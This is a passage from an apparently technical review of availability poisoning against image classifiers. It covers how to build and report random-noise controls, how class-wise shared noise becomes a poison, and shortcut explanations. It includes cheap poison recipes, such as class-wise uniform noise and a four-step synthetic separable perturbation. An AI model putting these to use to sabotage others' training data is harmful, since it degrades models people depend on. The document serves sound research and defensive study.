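An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows that a network learns little from random noise about any particular direction. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by perturbations aligned with its gradient. Training on such perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%. As controls, they trained networks with corner noise and with noise drawn uniformly within the same limit, and the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%. Training with noise as large as the crafted perturbations therefore hardly changed the error rate. They gave the same reason as the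 derivation above, that the expected product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero.

### Noise fixed once and noise redrawn at every pass

Bishop's analysis assumes that a new random vector is added to an image each time the network trains on it. The noise in a control, however, is usually fixed, like the poison it replaces. Fowl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes, so a network was trained on 50,000 noise patterns, 50 times each. If they had redrawn the noise at every pass, there would have been 2.5 million patterns.

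With fixed noise, the middle term of the loss can cancel only across images, not across passes. If the weights were chosen without reference to the noise, the term's average over n images is typically smaller than its value for one image by a factor of √n, or about 224 for CIFAR-10. In the running example this leaves less than 0.0002.

But the model is trained after the noise is added, so it can fit the noise itself. A linear model with 3,072 weights can almost always fit the correct labels of up to 3,072 images from their noise alone, but the resulting weights are useless on any other image. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and could in principle memorise the noise on all 50,000 images. Redrawing the noise on each pass through the data prevents this, because the noise memorised on one pass is gone on the next.

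Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied how the effect of noise changes with the number of draws per example. They made ℓ noisy copies of each example before training a simplified two-layer network that learns only its last layer. With many copies, training became equivalent to adding a weighted penalty on large weights, and in their simulations 70 to 180 copies were enough to come close to this. With few copies, test error peaked when the network was just large enough to fit all the noisy training data, which happened when it had about ℓ times as many adjustable weights as there were original examples. One copy, as in the noise control, therefore leaves the peak where it would be without noise. Their calculations rest on a conjecture that they checked by simulation, and the exact numbers don't carry over to a ResNet-18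 because it learns all its layers.

A large network trained on images with fixed noise still does well on clean images, probably because features of the pictures are easier to learn than the noise. The shape of a hull helps the network classify thousands of ships, while each noise pattern helps with only one image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that networks quickly learn simple signals, and may learn complex and unpredictable ones only after extracting useful features from the images' content.

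Redrawn noise also defends against poisons, which is another reason to keep it separate from the control. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) protected models from targeted attacks by adding a fixed, optimised perturbation to each image, and small random noise that they redrew at every training step. The random noise smooths the loss around each image, which stops a finely tuned poison from working. If researchers redraw the control noise but keep the poison fixed, they are comparing two training procedures as well as two perturbations.

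### Where the argument stops

The derivation does not predict the noise drop of 2.64 points. Regularisation often improves accuracy on new images, and Bishop began from experiments in which noise had done so, so a noise drop could even be negative. The loss of accuracy must come from effects that the simple argument leaves out or treats as small.

Bishop's result holds only for small noise, since he discards the higher-order corrections. In Dhifallah and Lu's simulations, test error fell to a single minimum as the noise grew, then rose. Liu and colleagues warn that large random noise can lower test accuracy by smoothing the loss too much. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, varying the share of noisy training images and using ten training runs for each setting. Accuracy on clean test images stayed fairly stable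 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 but fell at 0.3 and 0.5, particularly as the share of noisy images grew. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.1 is about three times the standard deviation of corner noise at 8/255, so the usual control lies below the range where the damage became clear. How accuracy changes between those points depends on the dataset and model, so researchers have to measure it at several values of ε.

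The argument is weaker for small datasets because the cancellation needs many images. With 50 images, the leftover middle term is about 32 times as large as with 50,000. A flexible model also has fewer images from which to learn features that would compete with the noise. The drop that noise causes on all of CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to experiments with a few hundred images.

Fine detail suffers even when the noise is small and the dataset is large, because patterns that vary less than the noise lose most of their weight under the shrinkage formula. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, described the same effect as a blur, in which the network learns an average of the correct output over nearby inputs. This does little harm if the task is to tell ships from frogs by their outlines, but it could do much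 more if two classes differ only in a faint texture, such as the plumage of two similar birds.

There is also a mismatch between training and testing, because the best model for noisy images is usually not the best one for clean images. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) compared three architectures trained on clean images with the same architectures trained on images corrupted by noise and other distortions. All three tended to do worse on clean images after training on corrupted ones. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found that, at a standard deviation of 0.5, networks trained on one kind of noise were most accurate when tested with that same kind. It attributes this to the networks learning to remove the particular noise they were trained on, which clean images don't contain.

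Researchers could separate mismatch from lost detail by testing the noise-trained model on both clean test images and test images with new noise of the same size. If the model does better on the noisy images, mismatch is lowering its accuracy on the clean ones. If it does about equally badly on both, lost detail is the more likely cause. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* includes both kinds of test. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy also fell on test images with matching noise. Mismatch can't explain that fall, so noise of that strength must have hidden detail the network needed.

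## Choosing the noise and matching its size

A limit of 8/255 caps the change to any pixel value, but noise within that limit can still vary in strength, smoothness and visibility. If the control noise is weaker than the poison, the noise drop is too small and the excess drop too large, which makes the poison's design look more harmful than it is. Noise that is too strong can hide a real effect of the design.

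### Choosing a norm

Most papers limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, as *When Priors Backfire* does to keep its changes imperceptible. Matching the control in the same norm is simple and keeps the noise within the poisoner's limit. This works badly when a few pixel values change much more than the rest, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change.

The rule-based poison of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues has this problem because single values in its perturbations can be very high. They therefore limited the ℓ2 norm and measured every poison in their comparison the same way. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) later measured the perturbations in several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The rule-based poison had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.99 and an average largest change of 0.09, or about 23/255.

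Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested their poison at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, shrinking each perturbation until its largest value was within that limit. Based on the averages above, the shrunken poison has an ℓ2 norm of roughly 0.35. Corner noise at 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so a control matched only in the ℓ∞ norm would be about five times as large as the poison in the ℓ2 norm. The mismatch would hardly matter here, because a ResNet-18 trained on the shrunken poison still scored only 20.49%. But a weaker poison of this kind could do more damage than noise with the same ℓ2 norm and still appear no more harmful than corner noise.

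The ℓ2 norm has the opposite weakness, since it allows individual changes far above 8/255. Changing the norm that limits a poison can also affect how well the crafting works. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rebuilt the error-minimising poison under an ℓ2 limit, they had to use the signed steps designed for the ℓ∞ norm because the usual ℓ2 steps did not bring the surrogate's error down to the required level. It is safer to craft the poison under its original limit, measure both norms of the finished perturbations, and fit the noise to those measurements.

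### Uniform, corner and Gaussian noise

Researchers generated random noise in different ways in three papers from 2021 and 2022. Huang and colleagues drew each value uniformly between −ε and +ε. Fowl and colleagues used corner noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew values from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled each pattern to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Their noise is a poison because they used one pattern per class, but the same scaling works for noise drawn separately for each image.

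The ℓ2 norm of a noise pattern is the square root of the number of values times their average square. With corner noise every square is ε². With uniform noise the squares average ε²/3. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this gives

> corner noise: ‖δ‖₂ = ε√d ≈ 1.74
>
> uniform noise: ‖δ‖₂ ≈ ε√(d/3) ≈ 1.00

The two controls have the same ℓ∞ limit, but their ℓ2 norms differ by a factor of √3. The ℓ2 norm of a single draw of uniform noise rarely differs from 1.00 by more than 2%, because so many independent values contribute to it.

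| Noise | Largest change | Root-mean-square change | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from −8/255 to +8/255 | just under 8/255 | 4.6/255 | 1.00 |
| Corner, ±8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Gaussian, rescaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1 | about 17/255 | 4.6/255 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian noise has almost the same ℓ2 norm as the uniform noise, but about 8% of the Gaussian values exceed 8/255 in magnitude. Clipping them to stay within the ℓ∞ limit also lowers the ℓ2 norm.

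Fowl and colleagues chose corner noise to match their own perturbations, in which most values were near the limit. Signed gradient steps tend to push values there. Each step moves every value by the same amount, however small its gradient, so a value that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the limit. Uniform noise is a weak control for such a poison because its average change is half as large and its variance is a third as large. By the formula for linear models, the smaller variance means it adds only a third of the penalty on large weights.

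Some optimised poisons lie further from the limit. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured average ℓ2 norms of 1.49 for the error-minimising poison and 1.45 for the error-maximising poison that Fowl and colleagues published in June 2021. A poison with a norm of 1.45 can have at most about 70% of its values at the limit. Measured by ℓ2 norm, corner noise is 17% to 20% too large to match these two poisons, and uniform noise is about a third too small.

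Liu and colleagues compared the three distributions while testing random noise as a defence against targeted attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, and redrew the noise at every training step. The noise level μ was 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual limit. Accuracy on clean test images was 93.50% without noise, 91.61% with uniform noise between −μ and +μ, and 89.31% with corner noise of ±μ. Corner noise lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as uniform noise with the same limit.

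Gaussian noise left accuracy at 89.46%, almost the same as corner noise. If μ is the standard deviation in Liu and colleagues' notation N(0, μ), the two kinds of noise had about the same ℓ2 norm but very different largest changes. This suggests that the ℓ2 norm predicts the damage from independent noise better than the largest change does, although the accuracy drops don't apply to fixed noise at 8/255.

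Differences of this size can change whether a poison appears to lower accuracy more than random noise does. If a poison had lowered accuracy by 4 points in the same set-up, its excess drop would be 2.1 points with the uniform control and −0.2 points with the corner control.

Corner noise is a sensible default for a poison with an ℓ∞ limit, because no other noise within the limit has a larger ℓ2 norm. A poison that does clearly more damage than corner noise would very probably also do more than uniform noise. If a poison does no more damage than corner noise, the researcher should check whether the noise had a larger ℓ2 norm than the poison.

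Experimenters can match the poison more closely by keeping the absolute size of every change in the crafted perturbation and randomizing only the signs. Before clipping, this noise has exactly the same norms as the poison. The sizes might still correlate with the label if, for example, the perturbations for all ship images were largest in the same places. Taking the sizes from the perturbation of another image, chosen at random from the whole dataset, removes this risk.

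### Clipping and pixel scales

Pixel values stop at 255, so if noise adds 8 to a pixel value of 253, software clips the result from 261 to 255, and the pixel changes by 2 instead of 8. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) points out that clipping makes a perturbation smaller than intended, and that scaling the perturbation up to compensate causes more clipping.

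They found an exact solution for the ℓ2 norm and other norms that sum over pixels. Let η be the factor that multiplies the perturbation, and let rᵢ be the distance from pixel value xᵢ to the end of the valid range in the direction of δᵢ. Then

> ‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖₂² = Σᵢ min(η²δᵢ², rᵢ²)

As η² grows, the sum rises in straight segments, and each segment ends when another pixel value reaches the end of its range. The algorithm sorts the pixel values by the η² at which this happens, finds the segment where the sum reaches the square of the target norm, and solves for η.

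For example, take three pixels with values 253, 150 and 100, and add δ = (+8, −8, +8). The intended ℓ2 norm is 13.9, but clipping reduces the first change to 2 and the norm to 11.5. To restore the norm, the other two changes have to grow from 8 to 9.7, which exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8. Rescaling therefore suits noise with an ℓ2 limit. With corner noise, researchers have to accept the smaller norm and report its value after clipping.

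On CIFAR-10, clipping seems to reduce the average norm only slightly. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) built a poison from four coloured blocks that moves every pixel value by 8/255, so its ℓ2 norm should be 1.74 before clipping. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average of 1.72, about 1% less, probably because of clipping.

Clipping removes much more of the noise in images with black or white backgrounds, such as scanned digits. In a purely black area, it removes half of the changes in corner noise and lowers the ℓ2 norm there by about 29%. The remaining changes all brighten the area, so the noise no longer averages zero. A poisoner who accounts for clipping while crafting can brighten black pixels and keep the full size, so control noise that loses much of its strength to clipping would be too weak.

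Mixing up pixel scales can cause a larger error. Many training programs standardise images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests attacks on images made from financial data, explains that perturbing standardised images requires dividing ε by the standard deviation and converting the clipping range. The standard deviations for CIFAR-10 are about a quarter of the pixel range. If a researcher forgets the conversion and adds ±8/255 to standardised images, the original pixel values change by only about 2/255, a quarter of the intended amount.

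### Spatial pattern and frequency

Two perturbations with the same norm can look very different. Independent noise changes neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways and looks like static, while a smooth perturbation might brighten one side of the image and darken the other. Smooth variation has a low spatial frequency, and fine detail has a high one. Independent noise is white, meaning it has the same average power at every frequency.

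*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* shows that noise of the same size can have very different effects depending on its pattern. The researchers gave each class a random pattern that moved every pixel value by 8/255, so the patterns had the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms before clipping. With four large blocks per pattern, a ResNet-18 never exceeded 24.51% clean test accuracy during training. With 1,024 blocks, one for each pixel, it reached 66.58% before its accuracy fell. Because every pattern identified the label, these scores measure how quickly a network learns each pattern, and noise unrelated to the label could behave differently.

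For that kind of noise, the shrinkage formula for linear models roughly predicts the effect. White corner noise mainly weakens fine textures and hardly affects broad outlines. Noise with the same ℓ2 norm but only the lowest 48 of the 3,072 frequency components has 64 times as much variance in each of those directions. A broad pattern with variance 0.1 then loses about 39% of its weight instead of 1%, while fine textures lose nothing. White noise is therefore a poor match for a smooth poison, because it damages different features.

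*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on spectral equalization cited earlier, found that existing poisons failed after a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, was applied to the training images. It concludes that the effective part of these poisons lies mainly in the high frequencies. Most of their power could still be in the low frequencies, because a perturbation can have low-frequency power that does little damage.

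To measure the power directly, a researcher can use their formula for the normalised power spectrum:

> P(u, v) = |D(u, v)|² / Σ |D(u, v)|²

D is the Fourier transform of the perturbation, which breaks the perturbation down into waves, and u and v are a wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies. The sum runs over all frequencies, so P is the share of the total power at each one. Cai and colleagues also compute the spectral entropy, −Σ P log P, which is higher when the power is more spread out. For a 32×32 image, a flat spectrum has an entropy of 6.9, and power confined to a tenth of the frequencies gives at most 4.6.

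The share of power at low frequencies is a more useful check than entropy alone, since a smooth perturbation and a grainy one can have the same entropy. Cai and colleagues separate low from high frequencies with a circle in the frequency plane. A circle whose radius is half the highest horizontal frequency contains about 20% of the power of white noise. A poison with 60% of its power inside that circle would need a smoother control than white noise.

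To match the whole spectrum, a researcher can take the Fourier transform of the crafted perturbation, keep the power at every frequency, and randomise the phases, which determine where the peaks of each wave fall. The inverse transform then gives random noise with the poison's spectrum and ℓ2 norm. This method does not preserve the ℓ∞ norm. If every value of the poison is ±ε, roughly a third of the values in the noise will exceed ε in magnitude. Clipping them changes the spectrum slightly and lowers the ℓ2 norm, so the researcher has to measure both again.

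Phase randomisation can also leave information about the label in the noise. In the rule-based poison, each class has a filter that does not respond to that class's perturbations. The overall strength of a filter's response depends on the power at each frequency and hardly at all on the phases, so noise with the same spectrum would still carry much of the information that identifies the class. The control should therefore use a spectrum averaged over all classes, or one from a randomly chosen image.

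### Visibility

Equal norms do not guarantee equal visibility. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. Cai and colleagues use it while crafting their poison. If independent noise leaves a window's average brightness unchanged, the standard formula, for pixel values from 0 to 1, reduces to

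> SSIM ≈ (2v + 0.0009) / (2v + s² + 0.0009)

Here v is the variance of the clean pixels in the window and s² is the variance of the noise. Corner noise at 8/255 gives an SSIM of about 0.48 in a smooth patch of sky, where v is 0, and about 0.96 in grass with v = 0.01. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 is a change with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but it keeps the SSIM of a mid-grey patch above 0.99.

To match visibility, a researcher can compute the average SSIM between the clean and poisoned images, then adjust the strength of the noise until the noisy images have the same average SSIM with the clean ones. This comparison is useful to an artist or a photo-sharing site, whose main limit is how bad the pictures may look. It doesn't replace the comparison at equal norms, because the norms will usually differ and the noise may be much weaker or stronger than the poison.

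Some similarity scores compare the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Cai and colleagues add such a score to SSIM in their crafting method. Such scores are a bad choice for matching a control to a poison, because many poisons work by changing those features. Random noise would need to be many times larger than the poison to change them as much, which would make the control far too strong.

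### Fixed noise and new draws

Control noise should stay fixed during a training run because the poison does. Huang and colleagues assume that a data owner can add a perturbation only once, when uploading the image. It is hard to predict whether redrawing the control noise would raise or lower accuracy, so redrawing it could bias the result in either direction.

Researchers should add the control noise to the stored images, as they do with the poison. Training programs usually shift and flip images at random on each pass, and anything in the stored image moves with it. If the program adds a fixed noise pattern after the shift, the pattern stays in place while the picture moves, which gives the network different training data.

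Noise that is fixed within a run can still differ between runs. If a researcher trains five control models on a single draw, the variation between them reflects only the randomness of training. If each model gets a new draw, the variation also includes the effect of the noise.

### Poisons without a natural norm

For poisons that do not add a small, bounded change to each pixel, additive noise may be a poor control, even if its norm matches that of the difference between the poisoned and clean images. A better control is usually the same kind of change, applied at random with the same settings and no link to the label.

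Single-pixel poisons show the problem most clearly. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel per image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class, chosen to differ most consistently from the original images. A ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 15.56%. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average ℓ2 norm of 1.07 for this poison, close to the 1.00 of uniform noise at 8/255. But its average ℓ∞ norm was 0.68, more than 20 times the usual limit, and corner noise matched to that norm would destroy the picture.

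The natural measure of size here is the number of changed pixels, which Wu and colleagues varied from one to four. A matching control would change the same number of pixels in each image, with positions and colours unrelated to the class. The researcher could randomly assign each image one of the ten combinations of position and colour that the poison uses. This removes only the link between the changes and the label, although the ℓ2 norm may differ slightly because each colour now replaces different original pixels.

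Blurring methods specify the strength of the change through filter settings rather than a norm. The class-specific filters mentioned earlier come from *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023). Each filter is a small grid of random weights for mixing neighbouring pixels, and the blur's strength depends on the size of the grid and a parameter that caps the weights. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average ℓ2 norm of 6.63 for the changes. Additive noise with that norm would change pixel values by about 30/255, which looks like obvious static rather than blur. Part of the norm may come from brightness changes, because the method also rescales the brightness of each image.

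Sadasivan and colleagues ran a better control. They drew one filter with the same settings and applied it to every image, whatever its class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 90.47%, compared with 94.66% on clean data and 18.48% on the poison. The blur itself therefore accounts for about 4 points of the drop, and linking it to the class accounts for another 72. Still, the one filter might be unusually mild, and a dataset with a single blur is more uniform than one with ten. Assigning the ten filters to images at random would match the poison more closely, but the effect is so large that this would be very unlikely to change the conclusion.

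The control matters more for colour remapping. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* tests a poison that applies an optimised function to the colours of each image, so that, for example, one shade of green becomes another wherever it appears. The changes can exceed 8/255 and are limited by other measures of distance. The poison was weak, as a ResNet-18 trained on it still scored 86.93%, while a similar network usually scores about 94% on clean data. Random recolouring might explain much of that loss, but it isn't in the paper's list of poisons. Additive noise of the same norm would be a poor substitute because it breaks up smooth surfaces, which recolouring mostly leaves intact. A better match would be a random colour function with the same limit on how far any colour can move.

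Shuffling, which moves perturbations from one image to another, works for poisons with and without a norm. Wu and colleagues used it to test what their trained networks had learned. They kept the label that belonged to the perturbation, and the network trained on their poison predicted that label 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on clean data. To turn this test into a control, a researcher would keep the label that belongs to the image and train a new model on the shuffled data. Apart from the effects of clipping, additive perturbations then have exactly the same norms and spectra as in the poison. However, shuffled error-maximising perturbations still contain features of real classes and might do more damage than random noise, so it's best to use both controls.

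### What to report

A reader can rebuild a noise control only if the paper gives the following details:

- The distribution, the limit and its norm, and the pixel scale (0 to 1, 0 to 255 or standardised).
- Whether each image, each colour channel and each pixel has its own draw.
- Whether the noise is fixed, and whether the program adds it before or after random shifts and flips.
- The clipping rule, and any rescaling afterwards.
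- The average ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of both the poison and the noise, measured on the final training images.
- The share of power at low frequencies and the average SSIM, for both the poison and the noise.
- For a poison without a norm, the settings that the control shares with it and the part that the researchers randomised.
- The number of noise draws and of training runs, with the random seeds or the code.

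For corner noise, most of this fits into two sentences: "We moved every pixel value by +8/255 or −8/255 (0 to 1 scale), with an independent random sign for each value in each image. We added the noise once, before augmentation, clipped the result to the range 0 to 1, and drew new noise for each of five training runs."

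## When noise is shared within a class and becomes a poison

Random noise is a mild control only when each image gets its own pattern. If every image in a class carries the same pattern, the noise becomes a poison, and at a noise level of 8/255 it can lower a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to about 10%.

The class-wise and sample-wise datasets differ only in whether every ship has the same noise. Nobody could tell them apart by examining one image, because a ship with class-wise noise is as grainy as one with sample-wise noise and has the same norms, frequency spectrum and SSIM.

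### Two forms of the same noise

Huang and colleagues tested both forms of their uniform noise on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 learned well from images with sample-wise noise, but with class-wise noise its accuracy on clean test images collapsed after about 15 passes through the data. They called this surprising and attributed it to the link between noise and label.

Their error-maximising perturbations had failed when each sample had its own, but they kept accuracy at or below 50% throughout training when all samples in a class shared one. In that set-up, sharing the perturbation within a class mattered more than optimising it.

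Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used class-wise random noise as an attack and named it P5. They wanted a range of poisons for studying defences, so they also built four using a network trained on clean data. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each version of CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training data | Perturbation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
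| Clean | None | 94.62 |
| P2 | Sample-wise, makes the image look more like its own class to the network | 61.35 |
| DeepConfuse | Sample-wise, from the generator of Feng and colleagues | 15.76 |
| P1 | Sample-wise, makes the image look like another class | 15.70 |
| P4 | Class-wise version of P2 | 13.58 |
| P5 | Class-wise, uniform random noise | 10.12 |
| P3 | Class-wise version of P1 | 9.40 |

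Only one of the five crafted poisons, P3, did more damage than the random one, P5. Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the gap of less than a point between the two poisons means little. The difference in generation time is much clearer, at about six seconds for P5 and more than five days for DeepConfuse.

P5 is less dependable than the table suggests, since in another of their tests it had no effect on a DenseNet-121, a different architecture.

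### How far a shared pattern moves an image

An image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Adding a pattern moves the point in the pattern's direction by a distance equal to the pattern's ℓ2 norm. At 8/255, this norm is 1.00 for uniform noise and 1.74 for corner noise. Clean images already vary along that direction, and a pattern is easy to detect if it moves images much further than they vary.

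Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Averaged over random directions, the variance of the images along a direction equals the average variance of a single pixel value, so the natural variation along a random direction is typically also a standard deviation of roughly 0.25.

> shift caused by a shared pattern, along its own direction: 1.00 to 1.74
>
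> spread of clean images along a random direction: about 0.25
>
> typical shift caused by sample-wise corner noise, along any fixed direction: about 0.03

The shared pattern moves an image by four to seven standard deviations along one direction, so a model that measured only that direction could usually detect the pattern. Sample-wise noise moves each image in a different direction, and its effect along any one direction is too small to distinguish from the natural variation.

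The ratio of 1.74 to 0.03 is about 55, the same factor that separated aligned perturbations from random ones in the linear classifier. With class-wise noise, the alignment develops during training as the weights fit the noise, so nobody has to align the perturbations in advance.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved a theorem about this effect. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every example in it correctly. They considered N images in C classes, with d pixel values each, and gave every class its own pattern of corner noise. The probability that the resulting dataset is linearly separable is at least

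> 1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. Let v_y be the pattern for class y. For an image x of class y, the scores are

> correct class: v_y·(x + v_y) = dε² + v_y·x
>
> any other class k: v_k·(x + v_y) = v_k·v_y + v_k·x

The term dε² is exact, because every value in v_y squares to ε². The other terms are sums with random signs, which tend to cancel. Suppose the products with x stay below dε²/3 in magnitude and the products of two different patterns stay below dε²/4. Then the correct class scores more than 8/12 of dε² and every other class scores less than 7/12 of it. The two exponential terms in the theorem bound the chance that some product exceeds its limit.

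As d grows, the exponentials shrink and the probability approaches 1. But the theorem guarantees nothing for images the size of CIFAR-10's, where dε² is only about 3 and the formula gives a large negative number. With 50,000 images and ten classes, a 99% guarantee would require colour images about 335 pixels on each side. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the classifier from their proof on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The best linear model they could train on clean CIFAR-10 reached 46.53% accuracy.

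### What the network learns

The ship is still in the picture, so a network could learn to recognise the ship instead of relying on the easy pattern. Kim and Sandoval-Segura tested this with a class-wise poison made of four random coloured blocks. They trained a network on the poisoned data and then added the patterns to test images. The network labelled 99.99% of the images correctly when the pattern matched the image's class, 0.25% when it belonged to another class, and 10.42% when they chose the pattern at random. A model that classified by the pattern alone would get almost exactly the same scores.

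This is also why researchers have to score a control on clean images. With only the poisoned data, they could mistake a model that fails on clean images for an excellent one. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on class-wise random noise, and it scored 100% on held-out images with the same noise but 10.46% on clean images.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, removed the pattern instead. They fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned images, which gave one weight vector for each of the ten classes, and removed each image's components along those ten directions. A new ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 90.37% accuracy, compared with 10.03% before the removal. Clean data gave 90.16% after the same procedure. Ten directions out of 3,072 therefore accounted for practically all the damage, and the remaining loss in accuracy came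 from the procedure.

Tao and colleagues suggest two related reasons why a network would neglect the rest of the image. One is simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label even when others would work too. The other is gradient starvation, in which one feature lowers the loss so much that the gradients become too small for the network to learn much else.

Tao and colleagues demonstrated the bias on a dataset that Shah and colleagues had introduced in 2020. Each image has a handwritten digit in its upper half and a CIFAR-10 picture in its lower half. A zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. An ordinary VGG-16 network scored 99.9% on test images with these pairings but 49.1% when the digits were random, about the same as guessing, because it had ignored the vehicles.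 Tao and colleagues then used adversarial training in which the digit half could change without limit. The score with random digits rose to 91.2%, which shows that the network could learn to use the vehicles.

A network can still learn useful features from images with class-wise random noise. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a network on such images and saved a copy after every pass through the data. For each copy, they kept all the layers but the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. The best copy reached 66.79% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for a network whose earlier layers had random weights. The useful features appeared in the first few passes, and further training on the noise destroyed them.

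### Shortcuts inside crafted poisons

Class-wise noise shows that a shortcut is enough to ruin a model. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether optimised poisons work the same way. They trained linear models to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone, using perturbations from five variants of existing attacks.

| Data given to the linear model | Training accuracy (%) |
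|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9 |
| Error-maximising perturbations, untargeted | 91.5 |
| Error-maximising perturbations, aimed at a chosen wrong class | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising perturbations | 100.0 |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0 |
| Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks, which use a mathematical approximation of very wide networks as the surrogate | 100.0 |

All five attacks are sample-wise, and none of their designers set out to make the perturbations linearly separable. Several different optimisation methods produced this property. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the type of surrogate was responsible. The surrogates had all used an activation function that makes a network piecewise linear, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth one and crafted two of the attacks again. The linear models still scored between 92.7% and 100%.

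They then reversed the test by building separable perturbations without any optimisation:

1. Assign each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a uniform patch of 8×8 pixels, and crop the result to the size of the image.
4. Scale the result to an ℓ2 norm of √d × 6/255, which is about 1.30 for CIFAR-10.

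A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these synthetic perturbations scored 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising perturbations and 6.25% for error-maximising ones. The synthetic perturbations took less than three seconds to generate, while the other two types took about an hour each. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* builds on this finding and generates its poison using only linear classifiers.

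The shortcut explanation doesn't account for the 6.25% score. A network that relied on an arbitrary pattern would classify about 10% of clean images correctly, so the lower score fits the earlier evidence that error-maximising perturbations contain features of the wrong class.

### Where linear separability falls short

Yu and colleagues concluded that linearly separable perturbations are sufficient for an availability poison, but when they drew a value for each pixel instead of each 8×8 patch, the perturbations were still separable and test accuracy stayed high. They had trained with the usual random shifts and flips, and shifting pixel-level noise by one pixel produces an almost unrelated pattern, whereas a shifted 8×8 patch still mostly overlaps its original position.

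Pixel-level class-wise noise can remain effective under the same shifts and flips, probably because it is identical across a class. With shifts of up to four pixels in each direction and an optional flip, one pattern has only 162 versions, and a network with several layers can learn them all. The pixel-level noise of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, varied from image to image.

Results from other datasets are harder to reconcile with sufficiency. In their 2022 paper on rule-based perturbations, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class one pattern of Gaussian noise and trained ResNet-18 models on four datasets. The noise had an ℓ2 norm of 3 for STL-10 and 1 for the other three.

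| Dataset | Clean data (%) | Class-wise random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 96.40 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.62 | 18.45 |
| STL-10 | 83.65 | 72.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.30 | 73.90 |

A hundred different random patterns in 3,072 dimensions are linearly separable, yet on CIFAR-100 they lowered the network's accuracy by less than 2 points. The number of examples per class may matter. STL-10 and CIFAR-100 have 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and SVHN averages more than that, so a network trained on either of the first two sees each pattern less often. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and class-wise patterns made of 16 patches did far more damage on CIFAR-100.

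A poison doesn't need to be linearly separable to work, either. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear test with more poisons. Almost all the perturbations were perfectly or nearly perfectly separable, but a linear model reached only 39.58% accuracy on the rule-based ones, compared with 53.88% on clean images. The rule-based poison was still one of the stronger ones in the comparison, since a ResNet-18 trained on it scored only 13.77%.

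Even 39.58% probably overstates how much a linear model can learn from the rule-based perturbations, because it is a score on the training data. A linear model for CIFAR-10 has 30,720 weights and can memorise part of that data. By a rough calculation, it would score close to 30% on 50,000 patterns of pure sample-wise noise.

The rule-based perturbations still contain a shortcut, but learning it requires a small convolutional network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that effective perturbations are simple, though not necessarily linearly separable. Simplicity is less precisely defined than linear separability and harder to test before training a victim model.

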